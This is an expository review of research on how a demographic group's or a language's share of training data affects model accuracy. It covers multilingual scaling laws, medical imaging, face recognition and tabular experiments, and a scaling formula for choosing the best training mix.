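**Dialects.** If language-identification software has no label for a dialect, it discards the text or files it under another language. The dialect's share of the corpus may therefore go unrecorded, and its speakers' results may be averaged into those for the whole language. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap in speech recognition accuracy between Black and White speakers, but it appeared to come from differences in sound rather than wording, so its size doesn't indicate how well a text model handles a dialect's grammar and vocabulary.

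### Experiments that vary the language mix

Because all these differences occur together, comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of a language's share of the training data. Longpre and colleagues instead trained their own models in 774 runs. The models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Some were trained on one language, some on two and some on many. The researchers measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting unseen text, in up to 48 languages.

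They started from a standard formula in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of text D grow:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. For a multilingual model, it is unclear what to count as D. Counting only the target language ignores help from the others, while counting everything treats a page of Chinese as equal to a page of Swahili for learning Swahili. Longpre and colleagues used a weighted sum:

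D = target-language text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + … + τ_other × all remaining text

Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language, and the formula also discounts text that the model sees repeatedly. The formula explained 98% of the variation in loss across multilingual runs, compared with 64% for the standard formula. On language mixes not used in the fit, it explained 82%, or 66% without separate weights for individual helper languages. Loss therefore depends on which other languages are in the mix, as well as how much text they add.

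To measure help between two languages, the researchers trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained another on an equal mix of the target and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needed ÷ 42 billion)

If the second language makes no difference, the model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If the model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the second language hindered learning of the target language.

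On average, training on a second language interfered with learning the target language. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. By the formula, those models needed about 12% and 20% more target-language text, respectively, than a model trained on the target language alone. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto interfered with every partner. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A. The researchers ran the full measurement for only 80 of the 1,444 pairs and estimated the rest from other training signals, so the scores for individual pairs are less certain than the averages.

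These pairs had plenty of target-language text, which is when a partner language helps least. For a language with little text, starting from a multilingual model and training further on that language alone beat training from scratch until the token budget reached 144 to 283 billion, depending on the language.

#### When adding languages lowers accuracy

Researchers call the loss of accuracy from adding languages to a model of fixed size the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues estimated it by training on K languages in equal amounts and fitting

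loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^−0.04/D^β

where D is now the text per language. The positive exponent means that more languages need a larger model. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it learns a little from the others. To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language. The cost in computation is the product of the two, about 3.8 times.

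Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the effect of a language's share of the training data from the effect of its amount of text. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the mix, then declined. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added to that, English could rise to 60% of the mix without harming performance in them. The decline in the first experiment therefore came from the smaller amount of text in the other languages, not from their smaller share.

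The same researchers then raised the number of languages from 25 to 400, with English fixed at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave scarce languages a larger share, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and average loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. This replaces text in the larger languages with text that is often noisy. Adding hundreds of languages in their natural proportions was nearly harmless because most of them contributed very little text, which also means the model would have learned little about them.

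The two studies differ on how much it helps for languages to be related. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script or family predicts more transfer between languages. Foroutan and colleagues found that English helped a group of Slavic languages as much as Russian did until the added language made up 60% of the mix, when Russian helped slightly more. Combining English and Russian worked best. One possible explanation for the difference is that transfer was already occurring among the Slavic languages in the second study, so adding another related language brought little extra benefit until their own text ran short.

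### How far the gaps have narrowed

The accuracy gap between languages has narrowed quickly on multiple-choice tests. In an earlier version of its table, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 reached 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 52.7%. The current figures are 98.5% for Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for Haiku 5.5. The two tables use different translations of the test, but that is unlikely to account for Haiku's 34-point rise.

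The remaining gap is larger on tests where a model has to write in a language than on tests where it only has to recognise the right answer, which takes less command of the language. *M-GATE* (2026) tracked translation quality over successive model releases. The average for languages with little training data rose from 0.33 to 0.51, with the best recent models reaching about 0.74, while the average for languages with plenty of data rose from 0.82 to 0.85. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating text through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on languages with plenty of data and 75.4 on African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7.

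One possible cause of the improvement is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In tests by Lundin and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, trailed by 22.9 points in African languages, compared with 34.4 for its ordinary model, V3, although the two were almost equal in English. Reasoning cannot fully explain Claude's gains, because the older Claude models also reasoned before answering. Better tokenizers are another possible cause. Somide found that African languages needed on average 3.31 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 2.38 times as many with Gemma 4's.

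The evidence on model size is mixed. Fable 5.2 has a much smaller gap than Haiku 5.5. But *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), which tested what models know about the structure of languages, found that greater capacity helped most where training data was abundant and did not make up for a lack of it. More or better text in languages with little training data may also have narrowed Fable 5.2's gap. Anthropic describes the training data for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, as a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no breakdown by language. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gain in Yoruba came from more Yoruba text.

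## Experiments that change a group's share of the training set

Researchers who control the training data can test the effect of a group's share directly. They fix the number of training examples, say at 10,000, and draw several training sets of that size in which one group's share ranges from 0% to 100%. They train the same kind of model on each set and measure its accuracy for each group on the same test examples. Because the results depend partly on which training examples are drawn, they repeat the procedure with new random draws.

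The results can be plotted as one line per group, showing how its accuracy changes with the mix. If share were the only cause of a gap, the lines would cross, with each group having the higher accuracy when it was the majority. If one line stays above the other at every mix, something else contributes to the gap. A line can also be flat, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Alloula and colleagues, where accuracy for older patients was the same at every share. Rolf and colleagues ran similar experiments on five datasets.

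### Medical images and the patient's sex

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 chest conditions using two public X-ray collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one called CheXpert. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Each random split of the NIH collection had 48,568 images and each CheXpert split had 27,147, with the same number of images of each disease for men and women. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

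Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained only on X-rays of men had a lower AUC for women, and models trained only on X-rays of women had a lower AUC for men. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC across the diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, even though this doubled the number of images from that sex. They concluded that diversity helps a model generalise. Another possible reading is that, once a model has enough X-rays of women, an extra X-ray of a man improves its performance on women about as much as an extra X-ray of a woman does.

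Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays in the NIH collection, so a few people could dominate the training. Weng and colleagues took one X-ray per patient, choosing one that showed disease where possible, and trained separate models for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used ten random splits, and their test sets had equal numbers of men and women.

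Each sex's share of the training set affected how well the models did, strongly for some diseases, but in most cases it did not change which sex they did better for. For collapsed lung in the NIH images, the models did better for men even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, the pattern was reversed. A physical difference between the sexes should produce a similar gap in both collections.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Cropping away the lower two-fifths of every image reduced accuracy slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They then trained models to detect collapsed lung on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model had trained on. The cause therefore seems to lie in the NIH test images or their labels,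 and changing the training mix would not remove it.

Weng and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they found signs that many labels were wrong. Software had produced the labels from written reports, and earlier work had found that it tended to label "no change from previous" as "no finding". If such mistakes were more common for one sex, even a perfect model would appear to perform worse for that sex.

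Experiments that report only overall accuracy can miss a gap between groups. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, trained models to detect COVID-19 from 1,400 X-rays, half of them from COVID patients. They varied the share of men among the COVID patients in eleven steps from 0% to 100%. Average accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% at every mix, and they concluded that sex did not bias the system. But they did not report accuracy for men and women separately, so a gain for one could have offset a loss for the other. The COVID images also came from a different collection than the rest, so a model could have scored well at any mix of sexes by learning to tell the two collections apart.

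Balancing a training set does not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023), Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues trained 50 models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They drew 432 people from 573 eligible participants in a larger study, matching the numbers and ages of men and women, and repeated the random draw ten times. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on patients and accuracy on healthy people, was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. Clinical tests showed little difference in how ill the men and women were. The study used only a 50/50 mix, so it cannot show how much a larger share of men would have raised accuracy for men.

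### Medical data and race

Two studies from 2025 found that the racial mix of the training set had a small effect on accuracy. Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, trained models to outline the prostate, which doctors need when planning radiotherapy. They matched 32 Black patients with 32 White patients of similar age and prostate size, all scanned at one site with the same type of scanner. They trained models on five mixes, from 0% to 100% Black patients, with 24 patients in each training set. By rotating which patients they held out, they tested every mix on all 64. They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

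Scores for Black patients rose by about 0.0055 for every 25-point increase in their share, while scores for White patients stayed about the same. The gap narrowed by about 0.006 per 25 points, or 0.024 over the full range. Only the model trained without any Black patients had a statistically significant gap in Dice scores, of 0.02. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise about 3% of the time. With five models, the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as 15%, and Alqarni and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for this. Both groups had their best results on three of the four measures when the training set was split 50/50.

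Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, used sensor readings from 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted a person's blood glucose an hour ahead from the past hour's readings. For each person, they trained eleven models, each on data from 100 other people, and raised the White share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. This made 2,255 training sets. They tested the models on that person's last week of readings.

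| White share of training data | Typical error for White participants (mmol/L) | Typical error for Black participants (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 100% | 2.01 | 2.06 |

Raising the share of White participants in the training set from 0% to 100% widened the gap by 0.04 mmol/L, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.08. The gap widened mostly because the error for White participants fell, though neither group's own change was statistically significant. By comparison, the error for children was 0.48 mmol/L higher than for adults. Thomsen and colleagues doubted that the racial difference was large enough to matter clinically. The table's figures come from straight lines fitted to the results, so they cannot show whether accuracy changes faster at one end of the range.

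Thomsen and colleagues then continued training each model on the person's own earlier readings. The widening of the gap fell from 0.04 to 0.02 mmol/L and was no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty range, −0.01 to 0.05, includes 0.04, so the study does not establish that personal data removed the effect. Personal data could plausibly do so, because a model trained on weeks of someone's readings depends less on other people's.

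Training a model only on one group may still leave that group with lower accuracy. The Transmitter's *Biases skew behavioral predictions from brain scans* describes a study in which neuroscientist Sarah Genon and colleagues used brain scans to predict people's performance on behavioural tests. When the researchers trained a model on about 400 Black participants, its predictions for other Black participants improved, but many were still less accurate than those for White participants. The researchers suggested that the tests and the templates used to process the scans may suit White participants better.

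### Face recognition

*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) started from the hypothesis that gender-balanced training data would give men and women similar accuracy. A later review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), reproduces the results for five training sets with different gender mixes but the same number of people and images. The table gives the percentage of same-person image pairs that the model recognised among the White people in one test set. The threshold allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons of different people.

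| Women's share of training data | Men | Women | Men's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

As in the chest X-rays, most of the gain came early, with women gaining 2.5 points as their share rose from 0% to 50% and only 0.3 points as it rose from 50% to 100%. Women's best result was lower than men's result at any mix with at least 25% men. The gap was smallest when women's share was 75%, but the average for the two sexes was slightly lower than at 50/50. Among the Black people in the same test set, women did best at a 75% share and slightly worse at 100%.

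Experiments with race also found that equal shares do not give equal accuracy. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), a training set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of three other groups produced less variation in accuracy between groups than one with 25% of each. Kolla (2022) ran 16 experiments with different racial mixes in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* and found that a uniform mix did not guarantee equal results and that image quality also had a large effect.

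Results in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how much a group gains from other groups' data. The study started with photographs of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four groups that the dataset labels African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian. The test has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each group, half of which show the same person, according to *Frequency Matters* (2025), which uses the same test. After training on the balanced set, accuracy was 96.67% for Caucasian faces, 94.88% for Indian faces, 94.22% for Asian faces and 93.38% for African faces.

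Neto and colleagues then removed half of one group at random and retrained. Each group lost between 0.9 and 1.5 points when it was the one cut. They also trained on a balanced set half the size of the original. Together, these runs show where the accuracy for African faces came from:

| African people in training set | Other people in training set | Accuracy for African faces |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 10,500 | 90.00% |
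| 3,500 | 21,000 | 91.92% |
| 7,000 | 21,000 | 93.38% |

Adding 10,500 people from other groups raised accuracy for African faces by 1.9 points, even though it cut the African share from 25% to 14%. Adding 3,500 African people then raised accuracy by another 1.5 points, more than twice as much per person added. Small differences between runs mean little, since accuracy for African faces also rose by 0.4 points when Neto and colleagues removed 1,000 people at random from the full set.

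Which people make up a group's share can matter as much as its size. Neto and colleagues used a classifier to score how strongly each person's photographs matched the dataset's ethnic label. Accuracy for African faces was 92.78% when they kept the 3,500 African people with the highest scores, and 89.95% when they kept the 3,500 with the lowest. Some of the low-scoring people were probably mislabelled. The choice made much less difference for the other three groups.

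The measure of the gap can also be misleading. Neto and colleagues divide the worst-served group's error rate by the best-served group's. When they halved the balanced training set, this ratio improved from 1.99 to 1.62, even though every group's accuracy fell and the accuracy difference between the best and worst groups grew from 3.3 to 3.8 points. The ratio fell because the best-served group's error rate rose by a larger proportion.

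*SynthFaces* (2026) reports that a model trained on a demographically balanced set of synthetic faces had an average error ratio between racial groups of 1.097, compared with 1.531 for a model trained on another set, Vec2Face. But the SynthFaces model was also less accurate overall, which may explain part of the improvement. The two training sets also differ in ways other than balance.

### Adding or removing people without fixing the total

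Some researchers change the mix by adding or removing one group's records, which also changes the total. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) did this with two small heart-disease datasets. The first covers 299 people with heart failure, 105 of them women, and the task is to predict who will die. The second covers coronary artery disease. Straw and colleagues balanced the sexes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic records by blending real ones. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

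| | First dataset, original mix | First dataset, balanced | Second dataset, original mix | Second dataset, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 209 | 272 | 522 | 715 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 84.2% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Missed cases, women | 36.0% | 85.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed cases, men | 28.5% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Straw and colleagues suggest that balancing may have hurt performance on the first dataset because it mixed records in which different features signal disease in men and women. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on men, with no conflicting records from women, was also only 72.4% accurate for men, compared with 84.8% for the model trained on the original mix.

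Straw and colleagues also seem to have created the synthetic women before they divided the data into training and test sets. The women-only model was trained on 136 records, but the dataset has only 105 women. The balanced training set's 272 records are 70% of 388, which is twice the number of men. If the synthetic women were created first, the balanced results come from different test sets than the original ones, and some test records are blends of women in the training data. This would make women look easier to classify than they are, and may account for part of the fall in missed cases in the second dataset. The two datasets are weak evidence about the effect of a group's share, in either direction.

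Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, cut the historically disadvantaged group's training records by 20%, 80% or 100% in seven datasets, leaving the other group's records and the test sets unchanged. They trained each model ten times. They measured the gap between the groups in true positive rate, the fraction of people with a positive label, such as "high income" or "disease present", for whom the model predicts that label. In a separate experiment, they kept all the records but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative.

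| Task and groups compared | Full data | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of group's positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
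| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing the group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, chest X-rays and income by sex. It narrowed the gap for income by marital status. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that fairness research overemphasises under-representation and that wrong labels do more harm. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out often produced a smaller gap than including it, though most of these differences were within the noise.

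The conclusion is well supported for the employment data, where the gap did not move. It is less secure for credit risk and local crime rates, where the gap varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable change. The first five tasks and credit risk also use tables with a few facts about each person or place, and their reported results come from a simple linear model, which may need few examples of each group. In the income data, women still made up about 9% of the training set after 80% of them were removed, and this was enough to keep the gap almost unchanged. The gap more than doubled only when no women remained.

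### Limits of the design

When the total number of training examples is fixed, adding examples for one group means removing examples from the other. If the majority's accuracy falls as the minority's share rises, the cause may simply be that the majority has fewer examples. Foroutan and colleagues found this with languages, where extra English did no harm until it displaced other text. Developers can often collect more data from a scarce group without discarding anyone else's, so a fixed-total experiment may exaggerate how much accuracy the majority would lose. Removing one group's records, as Ceccon and colleagues did, has more practical relevance because it shows what a group loses when a developer does not collect its data. But the model may also get worse for everyone because it has less training data.

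To allow a training set made up entirely of the smaller group, the total can also be no larger than the number of examples that group can supply. Alqarni and colleagues therefore trained on 24 patients when 48 were available. Klingenberg and colleagues halved their balanced set to match the size of a single-sex one, and accuracy fell so far that they dropped the comparison. A gap caused by too few examples shrinks as the total grows, so results from such small training sets may overstate the effect of share in a system trained on more data.

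Small test groups make real effects hard to detect. If a model finds 80% of cases in one group and 75% in another, the standard formula gives roughly 1,000 cases per group as the number a study needs for an 80% chance of finding that difference statistically significant. Each test set in the Alzheimer's study had 18 patients with the disease, about nine of each sex. Averaging over 50 models and ten random draws reduces the role of luck, but every draw came from the same pool of 573 people, so the averages are weak evidence of how the results would differ with other patients. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter version of the study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, recommends giving priority to well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing.

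Differing rates of positive cases complicate these experiments further, because changing the mix of groups also changes the overall proportion of positive cases. In the income data, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. Removing all the women raises the proportion of high earners in the training set from 25% to 31%, which can make a model more likely to predict a high income for anyone. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of cases of each disease for men and women, which isolates the effect of each sex's share but makes the training data less like the patients a hospital sees. Weng and colleagues let disease rates differ between the sexes, as they do in the two collections, so a change in their results could come from the mix of sexes or from the proportion of sick people.

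## A mathematical model of group size and group error

Most of these experiments measured accuracy at a few mixes. A formula fitted to the results would let a developer predict a group's error at untested mixes and calculate which mix gives the lowest overall error. Knowing which part of a group's error depends on the amount of data helps in building such a formula.

### The part of a gap that more data reduces

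Chen and colleagues split a gap between groups into differences in noise, bias and variance, which can cancel out. If one group has noisier outcomes and the other has fewer examples, a model may show no gap at first and develop one as the data grow. For yes-or-no predictions, variance can even lower the error, because when most training sets would lead a model to the wrong answer about someone, a model that disagrees with the majority is right.

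Variance is the part that more examples of the same kind reduce. To estimate how much of a gap it accounts for, Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

group error ≈ A × n_g^(−p) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, A and p set how far and how fast the error falls as n_g grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. This remaining error includes the noise and any lasting bias, so the difference in δ between two groups is the gap that more data would not close.

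One of their models predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Raising the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's missed-case rates by 40%. The fitted curves implied that gaps of about 0.04 in the missed-case rate and 0.08 in the false-alarm rate would remain even with unlimited data. Noise may explain much of these remaining gaps, since one method estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

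Another model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curve suggested that data from more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead.

Their third case was predicting a book review's star rating from its text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that more data could close the whole gap. But floors that low would also mean that a model with enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe because two readers can write similar reviews and give different numbers of stars.

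Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for women's books fell far below both the error for men's books and the 0.358 from the full data. The full training set also contained about 1,939 reviews of women's books, so having more of them cannot explain the improvement on 0.358. The improvement came either from having fewer reviews of men's books, which would suggest a compromise between the groups, or from a change of model, because this test used linear regression and the earlier figure came from a random forest.

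### The scaling formula

A curve that depends only on n_g ignores what a model learns about one group from the others. Rolf and colleagues therefore added a term for the total number of training examples, n:

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and the exponent p sets how quickly it shrinks as examples are added. With σ = 1 and p = 0.5, the term is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.05 for 400, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With p = 1, the same fourfold increase would cut it to a quarter. The second term is the error that examples from any group can reduce. Its size depends on τ², and its exponent is q. The last term, δ, is again the floor.

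If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data make no difference and τ is 0. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it so, σ is 0 and only the total counts. Rolf and colleagues worked out the linear model in which groups share slopes but have their own baselines. With noise of variance v and d inputs, a group's expected squared error is about

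v × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

The minimum error is v. Estimating the group's baseline adds v/n_g, and estimating the shared slopes adds about vd/n. With d = 50 inputs and n = 10,000 training examples, of which n_g = 100 come from the group, the baseline adds 1% of v and the slopes add 0.5%.

Both shrinking terms fall as data are added, so the formula assumes that an extra example from one group never makes the model worse for another, which is not always true. In the case of a model that must give everyone the same answer, the minority's error depended on the mix of the data and not on its size, and no choice of σ, τ, p and q reproduces that. The first term also grows without limit as n_g approaches zero, whereas a real model trained without a group still has finite error on it. Rolf and colleagues therefore apply the formula only above a minimum number of examples per group.

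### The share that minimises overall error

Suppose a developer can afford n examples and wants the lowest error over everyone the model will serve. Weighting each group's error by its population share γ_g, and writing n_g as α_g × n, gives

overall error ≈ sum over groups of γ_g × [σ_g² × (α_g n)^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g]

With n fixed, the second and third terms are the same whatever the mix, so only the first matters. Moving one example into a group lowers the overall error by an amount proportional to γ_g σ_g² ÷ α_g^(p+1). At the best mix this quantity must be equal for all groups, because otherwise moving an example from a group where it is low to a group where it is high would reduce the error further. Solving for the share gives

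α_g proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population and have equal σ, the smaller group should supply 25% of the training data when p = 1 and about 19% when p = 0.5. The table shows the first term of the formula for 1,000 examples and σ = 1.

| Minority's share of training data | Minority's error, p = 0.5 | Majority's error, p = 0.5 | Overall error, p = 0.5 | Overall error, p = 1 |
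|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.0400 | 0.00200 |
| 19% | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.0389 | 0.00164 |
| 25% | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.0392 | 0.00160 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0447 | 0.00200 |

Over-representing the minority lowers the average error because each extra example from a group reduces that group's error less than the one before. At a 90/10 mix with p = 1, adding one example to the minority's 100 lowers the minority's error 81 times as much as adding one to the majority's 900 lowers the majority's error. The minority has a ninth of the majority's weight in the average, so its extra example lowers the average error nine times as much.

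The average error falls only modestly, by 20% of the first term at p = 1 and 3% at p = 0.5, and the other two terms do not change. The minority's error falls much more, by 27% at p = 0.5, while the majority's rises by about 5%. At p = 1, going all the way to 50/50 does not raise the overall error. In the single-answer case, the same move nearly tripled the overall error, because one prediction had to serve both groups.

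Rolf and colleagues proved that when σ is equal across groups, every group smaller than average should get at least its population share of the training data. A group larger than average can also need more than its share. With groups of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% and p = 1, the 30% group should supply about 35% of the data. But unequal σ can cancel the increase. If the 10% minority's σ is a third of the majority's, its best share at p = 1 equals its population share of 10%.

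The rule also depends on the kind of model. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied a linear model that must use one set of coefficients for two groups whose true coefficients may differ. They first assumed that the developer knows how the inputs are distributed in each group, as a lender might from its application forms, and lacks only outcomes such as repayment. If the inputs are also equally spread in both groups, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its noise. With equal noise and weights of 90% and 10%, the best mix is 90/10, with no over-representation.

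The two results differ because the models treat a minority's data differently. In the formula of Rolf and colleagues, a poor estimate for the minority affects the minority in full. In a shared linear model, the same weighted average of the groups' coefficients applies to everyone, and the minority's coefficients have only 10% of the weight, so errors in estimating them have less effect on anyone's predictions. Fallah and colleagues find that the best mix moves towards equal numbers from each group when the groups' true coefficients are far apart and the developer must also learn how the inputs are distributed.

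### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas in fixed-total experiments on five datasets, with ten random draws for each mix.

| Task | First group and its population share | Second group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing in a photograph move by air or land? | Animals, 10% | Vehicles | 10,000 |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 and over, 43% | Younger patients | 4,092 |
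| How many stars did a book reviewer give? | History books, 38% | Fantasy books | 50,000 |
| Did an online student earn a certificate? | No education beyond secondary school, 16% | More education | 3,897 |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women, 50% | Men | 10,771 |

In the photograph task, overall error rose sharply when fewer than 10% or more than 80% of the training images showed animals. In the skin-lesion task, it rose sharply when fewer than 20% of the images came from older patients. Overall error in the other three tasks was less sensitive to the mix, although the best mix always included some examples of both groups. Between the extremes, overall error barely changed, but the errors of individual groups could change a great deal.

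The photograph result is less confounded than the skin-lesion result. Rolf and colleagues made both answers equally common in each group of the photograph task, so changing the mix of groups did not change the proportion of each answer. Among the skin lesions, 31% were malignant in older patients and 8% in younger ones. A training set with no older patients would contain about 340 malignant images, compared with about 1,280 in a set with only older patients, so the rise in error may partly come from having fewer malignant images.

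They also compared training that minimises average error with two alternatives. Reweighting makes a scarce group's examples count more, and group DRO, which they tested only on the two image tasks, minimises the error of the worst-served group. Both helped most when one group's share was close to zero, and the benefit shrank as the mix approached the best one. Group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than reweighting did. It also lowered overall error in the photograph task when animals supplied more than 70% of the images, and in the skin-lesion task when older patients supplied less than 20%. Reweighting had little effect on the certificate and income tasks, which used random forests, and it increased the error on book reviews.

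Neither method gained as much as a well-chosen mix did. Reweighting gives a group with 10% of the population and 1% of the training data ten times the weight, but the model still learns from the same few examples. Because the result depends so heavily on those examples, it varies more from one draw to the next. Rolf and colleagues proved that for a fixed model and almost any weighting, a different mix of examples with different weights estimates the same weighted error with less random variation.

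#### How well the formula fitted

To fit the formula, Rolf and colleagues also varied the total number of examples, which gave 1,240 training runs for each dataset. The fitted curves followed the main trends. In the photograph task, τ was close to zero for both groups, so images of vehicles hardly helped with animals, or vice versa. In the skin lesion task, younger patients benefited from older patients' images, but older patients gained almost nothing from younger patients' images. In the three tasks without images, the total number of examples affected a group's error more than the number from that group.

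In some tasks, the fitted exponents weaken the case for over-representation. They were about 0.5 for photographs, but 0.13 to 0.20 for skin lesions and 0.02 to 0.21 in the other three tasks. At p = 0.2, the best share for a 10% minority with equal σ is about 14%, not 25%. The exponents also differed between groups in the same task, whereas the optimal-share rule assumes they are equal.

Individual numbers in the fits were often unreliable. For history books, the fit gave a floor of 0.41 stars. For fantasy books, it gave a floor of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.72, and a first term with an exponent of 0.02. A term with that exponent falls by only 6% when the number of examples grows twentyfold, so over the range of the data it looks the same as a floor. With unlimited data, however, the error would fall to zero under the fantasy fit but not under the history fit.

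One experiment contradicted the assumption that more data never lowers accuracy. Rolf and colleagues removed one study at a time from a training set of 16,965 skin-lesion images drawn from several studies. Removing a study usually lowered accuracy on its own images, but removing studies with few malignant lesions could raise accuracy on studies with many. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 images, all benign and easy to recognise by the coloured dots on them. Training without SONIC raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, even though the training set was more than two-fifths smaller.

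### Choosing a share from a pilot sample

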